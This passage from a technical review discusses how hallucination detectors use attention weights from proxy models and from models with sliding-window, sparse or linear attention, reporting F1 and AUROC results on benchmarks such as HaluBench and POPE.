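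Companies that offer closed models don't give users the attention weights. A detector can instead use the attention of a small open model, called a proxy, run on the document and the closed model's finished answer. Volodichev and colleagues trained detectors on Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On two of three datasets, the detector using the 4B proxy had a higher F1 score than the best of nine language models prompted as judges. *HalluWord* (2026) also uses a shared external model, for answers about images, as an alternative to mapping each new model's hidden states into the space of an old probe.

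These experiments include a nested comparison, which most studies of attention and hidden states lack. Adding attention features to hidden states or output probabilities significantly improved F1 in six of the 12 combinations of proxy and dataset, and never significantly lowered it. With the 8B proxy, adding 64 attention features raised F1 from 0.742 to 0.791 on HaluBench, but only from 0.670 to 0.671 on TRIVIA+. The hidden-state probe was fairly weak because it used one middle layer compressed to 64 numbers.

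A proxy model can check an answer against a document, but it is poorly suited to detecting closed-book errors. Its attention to a basketball player's name depends on whether it has learned about the player, and the closed model may have learned far more.

### Models without a full attention map

Some open models use modified forms of attention to process long texts with less computation. With sliding-window attention, a token can attend only to a fixed number of tokens before it, so a name outside the window gets no attention in that layer, however much the model learned about it in training. With sparse attention, a token attends only to a selected subset of the earlier tokens, so a weight of zero may only mean that a token wasn't selected. A detector would have to account for these limits, and the software from Volodichev and colleagues doesn't yet support sliding windows.

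Linear attention removes the map altogether. The layer keeps a matrix S, which it updates with each new token. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives the rule for one such design, Mamba-2:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Here v_t and k_t are the new token's value and key, and α_t makes older content fade. The layer multiplies S by the query to get its output, so it never computes a separate weight for each earlier token. A coefficient for each one can still be calculated. For example, if the query's dot products with three successive keys are 4, −1 and 1, and α is always 0.5, the coefficients are 1, −0.5 and 1. But these coefficients can be negative and don't add up to 1, so existing scores such as the lookback ratio wouldn't mean the same thing.

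Qwen3.5 9B, an open model from 2026, has ordinary attention in only eight of its 32 layers. The others use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that can overwrite what earlier tokens stored. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on Qwen3.5 using only the eight ordinary layers. The detector compares each head's division of attention with that head's average on correct text. The table gives AUROCs for the detector and a hidden-state probe on Qwen3.5 and an earlier model.

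| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL 8B, attention | Qwen3.5 9B, attention | Qwen3.5 9B, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (yes/no questions) | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| AMBER (yes/no questions) | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| M-HalDetect (captions) | 0.859 | 0.823 | 0.752 |
| COCO-Caption (captions) | 0.970 | 0.960 | 0.973 |

Attention weights from a quarter of the layers were evidently enough for these tasks, though the detector was trained on Qwen3.5 itself and the errors all concerned images. In a closed-book question, information about the name could reach the last token through the linear-attention layers, where a detector like SAT Probe has no attention weights to measure. It is not known whether weak attention in the remaining layers would still predict a wrong answer.

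### Finding the constraint automatically

SAT Probe also needs the constraint words as input, whichever model it is used on. GPT-4o could pick them out of factual questions, as it did for instructions in *When Thinking Fails*, but calling a larger model for every question could cost more than the detector saves.

LEMON and the attention-pooling probe from Miftakhova and Zaytsev can be used without identifying which words in the prompt matter. LEMON merges the whole prompt into one point, and the probe learns its own weighting of the prompt. Unlike SAT Probe, however, neither gives a separate score for each constraint.
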